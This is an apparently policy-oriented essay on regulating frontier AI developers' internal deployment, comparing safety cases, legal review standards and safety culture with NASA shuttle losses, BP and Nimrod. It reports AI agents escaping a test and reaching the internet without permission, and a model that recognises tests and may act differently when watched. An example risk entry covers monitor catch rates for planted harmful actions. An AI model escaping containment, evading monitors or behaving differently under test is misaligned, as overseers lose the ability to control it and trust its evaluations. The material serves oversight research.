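A developer would have to report on any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released. If a new system undermined the previous argument for safety, the developer would have 14 days to send a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to send a new report by 10 March 2026, two weeks after staff began using the model. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April.

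The guide also requires developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, admit uncertainty and explain any missing evidence. Developers would give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because those details could help a thief.

The table below is an example entry on the first danger, with an invented company and figures. It names the decision-makers and gives an expiry date, which the guide does not require.

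| Part of the entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 3 March, 500 engineers may use the model for programming. It may edit a test copy of the code but not the shared code. The head of infrastructure made this decision, and the head of safety can reverse it. |
| Means | The model completes 60 per cent of a sample of our real programming tasks. Our best public model completes 45 per cent. We no longer rely on lack of ability. |
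| Motive | We saw no serious misbehaviour in 3,000 test sessions. |
| Opportunity | Testers planted 100 harmful actions, and our monitor caught 90. |
| Uncertainty | Our tests cannot exclude serious misbehaviour in one session out of 1,000. We expect 2,000 sessions a day. |
| Strongest counterargument | The model recognised many of our tests and may behave differently in real work. |
| Missing evidence | Nobody has tested sessions longer than four hours, so staff may not run them yet. |
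| Expiry | Permission ends on 17 March unless the head of safety renews it. It ends at once if the model disables monitoring or hides an action. |

A reader can work out from the figures what risk the company is accepting. If the model misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, there will be two serious incidents a day among staff. The monitor misses one in ten, so about one incident every five days will go unnoticed. This estimate is pessimistic because it uses a rate of misbehaviour that the tests cannot exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. But a manager who has to sign the entry must accept that possibility, restrict the model further or order more tests. If another 27,000 sessions also showed no misbehaviour, the estimate would fall to one unnoticed incident every 50 days.

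A less candid company could summarize the same evidence as "Extensive testing found no serious misbehaviour, and strong monitoring addresses the remaining risk." That summary is arguably true, but nobody could use it to question the decision.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview is closer to the detailed entry. It separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed, then applies both estimates to six specific routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It also includes admissions that a cautious lawyer might have removed. Anthropic wrote that it had not measured how well it screens training tasks for flaws, and that it had trained the model on some flawed ones. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and said this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

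The report still came too late to affect the decision to let staff use the model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report also showed that admitting known errors does not make the whole argument sound.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports cannot replace technical safeguards and are only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess them. Under their test for acceptable risk, a company need only argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that from AI systems and other tools already available to the public. If public models become more dangerous, a company could therefore justify more dangerous internal use without improving its safeguards.

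### The record in other industries

During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. A plant had to study its production process and set goals, but it generally did not have to carry out the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared changes in pollution at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. The laws cut reported toxic releases by nearly 30 per cent. The effect faded after about six years.

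This is the best evidence that a duty to think and write can change what companies do. The large sample and the comparison group make it less likely that a general decline in pollution explains the result. But plants reported their own releases, so part of the fall could reflect changes in how they counted. The effect could have faded because managers soon found the cheap improvements, or because planning became routine. A factory can also save money by wasting fewer chemicals and measure its progress every year, whereas an AI developer that restricts a useful model loses time and may never learn whether it prevented any harm.

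British offshore oil operators have a stricter duty. Since the 1990s, they have had to submit a safety case and get the Health and Safety Executive to accept it before running an installation. The requirement followed the 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. No platform disaster of that size has happened in British waters since, but the government also changed the regulator and the equipment rules, so it is hard to credit the safety cases alone.

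Oil and gas leaks are common enough to be a better measure. The Health and Safety Executive counted 61 major or significant leaks in 2008–09, the fewest it had recorded, but 85 the following year. Between 2004 and 2007, its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Those installations needed accepted safety cases to operate, but an operator can describe a sound maintenance system in a safety case and then fall behind on the work.

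In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case should have identified the probable cause of the fire, fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". The people responsible assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, caught the errors.

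The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the equipment write them. This is good advice for AI developers, whose reports can run to hundreds of pages. But a shorter document would not have saved the Nimrod if its writers had still started by assuming the aircraft was safe.

In financial reporting, companies have often failed to disclose weaknesses when doing so could hurt them, even though the law required it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of public companies must state each year whether their internal controls would catch serious accounting errors. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because their controls had been weak. Only about a third had disclosed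 the weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years. The sample excludes companies that fixed their controls because of the law, so it does not measure how often the duty worked.

A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found that companies that had kept quiet about their weaknesses were no more likely to face penalties than those that had disclosed them. Lawsuits and the departure of managers were more common at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses and then had to correct their accounts. An AI developer that admits to a gap in its monitoring could likewise be giving a future opponent evidence to use in court. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by ensuring that companies face worse consequences for hiding a known weakness than for disclosing it.

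### How closely should a court look?

A written reason constrains a company only if someone can reject it. How easily a court or regulator can reject it depends on the standard of review, which is the test they apply when judging someone else's decision.

The most lenient standard is the business judgment rule, which courts use when shareholders sue directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it will not overturn a decision just because the outcome was bad. But directors can lose this protection. In 1985, Delaware's highest court ruled against Trans Union's directors, who had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. In 2021, a Delaware court let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors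 had failed to set up any system for overseeing aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Money recovered in these lawsuits compensates the company for its losses and does not go to the families of people killed in crashes.

Reasonable care is stricter because the court judges the precautions themselves. A company cannot excuse itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In a 1932 case about two barges lost in a storm, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have received weather warnings, although few tugs had them. The person suing must usually prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence.

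The strictest of the three standards puts the burden of proof on the company. In a British prosecution over workplace safety, an employer that says it did everything reasonably practicable has to prove it. Safety cases work similarly, since an operator that cannot convince the regulator is not allowed to operate.

These standards would affect the four decisions differently:

- **Choosing which capabilities to research:** None of the standards would constrain this much. Directors can defend almost any research plan as business judgment, and a victim would struggle to connect an injury to a choice made years earlier. A burden of proof fits early research badly.
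- **Reading test results:** The burden of proof would have the most effect, because doubt would count against release. Anthropic applied such a rule to itself when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards.
- **Internal deployment:** The burden of proof would work here too if the company had to meet it each time it gave a model more users or permissions. Reasonable care would matter mainly after harm to outsiders, who otherwise might never learn of the decision.
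- **Responding to early warning signs:** Reasonable care fits best. A court could ask whether a careful company would have let tests continue in late May, when OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A burden of proof would matter mainly when a company wanted to restart after a shutdown.

California's law could make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about safety concerns. Large developers must let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to those who do, and share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Directors who ignore a warning received this way would find it harder to rely on the business judgment rule.

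### Has any AI company paid a penalty?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer was known to have paid a penalty under any of these reporting duties. New York's were not yet in force, and the European Commission was still considering whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. California's duties, under SB 53, had applied for 11 months, but the law did not cover the OpenAI breach, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, considers that a mistake.

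*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations.

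OpenAI's public statements are central to the state's case against it. The state alleges that the company assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on this yet. If OpenAI loses, other developers may monitor their tests more carefully, or their lawyers may delete such assurances. Laws that required specific statements about monitoring would make it harder to delete them.

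The complaint also describes the attack as the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. To support that claim, the state will probably need emails, alerts and notes that employees wrote before anyone expected a lawsuit.

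## Studies of hazardous organisations: does culture decide?

California will have to show that OpenAI's culture made the Hugging Face breach predictable. Sociologists and accident investigators have made similar claims about other hazardous organisations. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart.

### Challenger: accepting a known fault

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings should have kept it in. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had recommended a delay because NASA had never launched a shuttle in such cold weather.

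The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents, and found that NASA managers had followed the safety rules before the Challenger disaster. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan concludes that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct", contrary to the common belief that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

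The boosters' designers had predicted no damage to the O-rings. When a booster came back with an eroded ring, the engineers and managers responsible for it first treated the damage as a new risk. They then found a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and classified the risk as acceptable. Most flights showed no damage, which made each case look isolated. When worse damage appeared, the group compared it with the damage it had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

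The group became surer of its judgment with every successful flight. It also worked under what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which engineers had to support arguments with numbers, keep to budgets and follow procedure. The group did all of this, which reassured its members that they were right. Others at NASA could not easily see the problem. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on short briefings from the people whose work they were checking.

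On the eve of the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had rushed their charts, and NASA managers found errors in them. One manager asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, and a vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". They voted to launch. When the call resumed, the Thiokol engineers who still objected said nothing, so nobody at NASA knew they disagreed.

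After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. The booster group already had the data. A rule requiring that comparison before a launch in unusual weather might have saved the crew, but only if someone had thought to write the rule beforehand.

### Columbia: the same pattern again

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters and changed its launch reviews. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

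The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a process very like the one before the Challenger accident. The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam strikes, but engineers came to see them as a maintenance problem because technicians could replace damaged tiles between flights. NASA classified foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, an unusually large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this event a lower priority than earlier foam losses and let the deadline for a fix slip until after Columbia's flight.

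Engineers learned of the strike the day after Columbia's launch and asked for military images of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for images, which the engineers could not do without the images. Managers had reversed the burden of proof by asking staff to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

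A written warning did not help either. In October 2002, the shuttle programme predicted that moving some of Boeing's work from California to Houston would increase the risk to flights, because few experienced engineers were willing to move. The new team in Houston then used a computer model to estimate the damage to Columbia. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model could handle, but nobody asked the engineers in California to check the estimate.

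NASA's staff stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts, but they had classified foam as a minor problem. NASA officials told the Board that any employee could halt work at the first sign of trouble. A survey asking whether NASA valued safety might well have produced good scores.

### Culture, structure and schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It also blamed the White House and Congress for budget limits and for schedules that suited a routine service rather than an experimental vehicle. Staff were working evenings and weekends to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. NASA had cut its safety staff, and one person held at least three safety posts. Safety offices got their money from the programmes they checked,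 which government auditors had criticised in 1990. The Board thought that requiring everyone responsible to sign off on a launch left nobody accountable.

These causes are hard to separate. A safety engineer who stays quiet in a meeting may have picked up the habit from colleagues, or may need the chair's approval for next year's budget. The Board's choice of remedy suggests which cause it thought easier to change. It considered reforming management practices, which could have improved the culture, but saw "critical limitations" in doing so. It preferred to give an independent body, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, authority over technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

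Vaughan's study and the Board's report support each other less than they seem to because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents. Both investigations also started from a disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations with similar habits never had one.

The Board did examine some safer organisations, including the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. If the accident rate were one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be about 0.4 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation. The programme's leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers have to look for weaknesses themselves. But the programme also separates authority over safety from responsibility for costs and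 schedules, and its director serves for at least eight years, so its record cannot show whether the habits or the structure matter more.

The Aerospace Corporation provides better evidence for structure. This government-funded research centre uses its own engineers and laboratories to check Air Force rockets from design to launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these rockets, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The independent checks may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force may also have used better-tested rockets or spent more on each launch.

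### Measuring culture before an accident

Many researchers measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much their employer values safety. They give employees a questionnaire and compare the scores with accident records. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a critical review of safety culture research, describes a field full of competing models and measures that give companies unreliable guidance.

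A correlation between low safety scores and accidents does not show which came first. Suppose two factories have the same habits, and one has an explosion in January. In March, its workers rate their employer lower on safety. A researcher who compares the scores with the past year's accidents will find that the factory with the lower score had the explosion, although the explosion caused the low score. Combining many such studies gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but doesn't remove this problem. Researchers can reduce it by giving the questionnaire first and counting only later accidents, though a more dangerous workplace might still produce both low scores and more accidents.

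Disasters are also too rare for this method. Suppose a good culture halves a site's yearly chance of disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If researchers followed 100 sites with a good culture and 100 without for ten years, they would expect half a disaster in the first group and one in the second. Researchers therefore tend to count common injuries, which may have different causes from disasters. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, BP also judged safety largely by individual injuries, such as those from slips and falls. These were becoming less common, so BP wrongly believed that it was also controlling the risk from the design and maintenance of its plants.

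Good survey scores can also come shortly before a serious failure. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes Stian Antonsen's research on an offshore platform whose staff gave fairly good answers to a safety culture questionnaire. Within months, the platform came close to a catastrophe. An inquiry into the event gave a much less reassuring picture than the questionnaire had.

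Comparing sites under the same rules would be a better test of culture, because the rules could not explain a difference in safety. A comparison of BP's five American refineries comes fairly close. The company's surveys found that attitudes to safety differed significantly within and between the sites. BP named workers' fatigue as one cause of the explosion at one of them, but workers were also tired at sites that had no major accident. An independent panel traced the fatigue to managers who relied on overtime instead of hiring more people. Because only one of the five sites had such an explosion, nobody can tell whether attitudes were the reason.

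Outside testers could measure habits at AI companies more directly. With each board's permission, they could plant 20 harmless anomalies in the company's logs and count how many were reported to the head of security within a day. If four companies with the same written procedure scored 18, 17, 9 and 5, the procedure could not explain the difference. The testers would still have to find out why some anomalies did not reach the head of security, because a low score might reflect too few staff rather than poor habits.

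### What critics object to

Investigators sometimes infer a bad culture from an accident and then blame the accident on the culture. Silbey finds a related problem in research on "high-reliability organisations", which supposedly avoid accidents through training, backup systems and close attention to small failures. When an organisation with these features has an accident, researchers tend to blame poor management or change their definition of success.

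A lack of accidents doesn't prove that a culture is good either. Silbey cites Scott Sagan's research on American nuclear weapons, which have never caused an accidental nuclear explosion but have come close several times. In 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. Rival military groups learned little from near misses because they kept information about them to themselves.

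Silbey's main objection is that talk of safety culture hides differences in power and tends to shift responsibility to the workers with the least authority. After the 1984 gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an industry spokesman contrasted American attitudes to safety with those in other countries. Eight months later, a similar accident happened at the company's plant in West Virginia. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2014) likewise argues that safety researchers have paid too little attention to power and politics. At OpenAI, blaming culture could draw attention to the on-call staff who let a test continue, and away from the executives who decided how much monitoring to pay for.

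Le Coze reports that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins would drop the phrase "safety culture" and instead study how an organisation's whole culture affects safety. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) also warn that the concept of safety culture can lose analytical rigour. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises earlier theories for confusing reliability with safety. A test system that runs every night without fail is reliable, but it is unsafe if the agents inside it can escape.

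These objections are a good reason to distrust cultural explanations that don't trace how culture affected a decision. They weaken Vaughan's study less, because it follows particular people through particular decisions. Power and culture can also reinforce each other. An engineer who has watched a manager humiliate a colleague for delaying a launch may stay quiet without being ordered to.

### Could something else do the same work?

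Lawmakers cannot easily order a company to have good habits, but they could require some of the measures in this table.

| Measure | Decisions it would help most | Where culture is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety officer with a veto | Reading test results; internal deployment | Works if the officer has separate funding and testers, but is weak if staff supply all the evidence |
| Internal audit | Internal deployment; responding to warning signs | Can find missing controls, but executives or the board may ignore the findings |
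| Protected whistleblowing | Responding to warning signs; internal deployment | Helps when managers suppress a known danger, but not when everyone thinks it is normal |
| Liability | Reading test results before release | Influences executives who foresee both the harm and the penalty |
| Pay tied to safety | Choosing which capabilities to research; internal deployment | Can change managers' priorities, but may encourage them to hide incidents |

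In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to every shuttle launch, so it could stop any of them. Such a group might still have approved the O-rings for years, because NASA's safety officials had accepted the same evidence as everyone else. It could have made a difference the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay and nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call. A veto is most useful once someone has raised a doubt, as with the first results on Astra. It would have helped less with OpenAI's message board, because the security leaders did not know about it.

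In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose auditors who report directly to the board, a check that few AI developers have documented. The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and how the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay useful for longer than audits of models, which need scarce experts and soon go out of date. The frequency of audits also matters, because developers release a major model about every 110 days, and a company audited yearly would release about three between audits.

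An audit of OpenAI's systems could have found that nobody was monitoring its cybersecurity tests. But two employees had already warned executives about monitoring, so another warning might have changed nothing unless the board insisted on a response. Gomez and colleagues note doubts that auditors can be independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Auditors who only check compliance would also have missed the problem at NASA, because the booster group was following its procedures.

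Whistleblower protection relies on someone believing there is a serious danger. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The exception said nothing because NASA's customs limited who could speak. In 2003, NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but engineers who had discussed the danger to Columbia by email did not raise their concerns with the shuttle's managers. They later explained that people "need to stick to their expertise", a belief that legal protection against dismissal would not have changed.

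Vaughan thinks penalties do little to deter a dangerous practice once it seems normal, because people expect the practice to bring benefits. Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence in only two that people had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. Companies may respond more strongly to fines, though Vaughan warns that fines can also increase the financial pressure that leads to violations. She suggests making top executives responsible for matching their goals to the resources available. For an AI developer, this could mean delaying a launch when the safety team has too few people to finish its tests.

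BP's experience shows how badly a bonus tied to the wrong measure could work. An AI company that rewarded managers for having few incidents would give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting them. It could instead base bonuses on finishing safety tests before internal deployment, or on how many planted anomalies staff reported. Managers would still try to do well on whatever the company measured, perhaps neglecting other problems.

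### Indispensable, replaceable or too vague?

NASA had written rules, formal reviews, safety staff and outside advisers before the Columbia accident, yet managers still missed the danger. This is good evidence that culture is indispensable, because all these checks depended on somebody treating foam strikes as a danger worth investigating. The argument is most convincing for early warning signs, because a veto or an audit can force a company to act on a report, but an employee who sees something odd must first decide to write one.

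The Columbia accident is weaker evidence that strong checks would fail, because NASA's safety offices had neither independent funding nor the power to stop a launch. The Aerospace Corporation had its own engineers and laboratories, and the rockets it checked failed much less often. A similar body could replace much of an AI developer's judgment about test results and internal deployment, because the company can be required to ask before going ahead. The Federal Aviation Administration's second review of the Boeing 737 MAX also shows that outsiders can correct a company's mistake once they know where to look.

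Critics who find culture too vague have a good case against a law that simply demands a "strong safety culture". A company could comply with posters and training courses, and an inspector would struggle to prove it had done too little. Independent budgets and the power to stop a launch are much easier to check. But a vague concept may still refer to something that affects safety, such as whether staff report problems they see. Lawmakers could test for that behaviour without defining culture.

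None of these measures would have much effect on the choice of what to build. NASA's leaders won support for the shuttle by promising cheap, routine flights, and engineers spent years trying to meet a schedule that the shuttle could not safely sustain. An AI developer's leaders make a similar choice when they promise investors an automated researcher by a certain date. A safety officer could object to the plan, but the executives pushing to deliver it would also decide the officer's budget.

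### From shuttles and refineries to AI

The process Vaughan describes could easily happen at an AI company, where developers work with new technology, expect odd results and often have deadlines. OpenAI's responders may have seen their agents' activity in June 2026 as normal for a hacking test, much as NASA's engineers saw foam strikes as normal for a launch.

NASA flew the same basic shuttle design for years, so its staff had time to get used to faults. AI developers replace their models within months, which gives staff less time to get used to a particular fault. But the faster turnover also makes a good record with one model weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

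Refinery workers may die if they ignore a leak, whereas most of the people at risk from an AI model work elsewhere. AI staff therefore have less personal reason to speak up, and lessons from industrial plants may overstate how willing they are to do so. The Navy's reactor programme is also hard to copy, because it has no commercial rivals and its leaders stay for years. Rules that bound all AI developers could reduce competitive pressure, but they would not make AI as well understood as a naval reactor.

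Vaughan could not compare how two organisations handled the same eroded O-ring, because there was only one shuttle programme. Several AI developers run similar tests and keep detailed logs, so investigators with access to the logs could make that kind of comparison.
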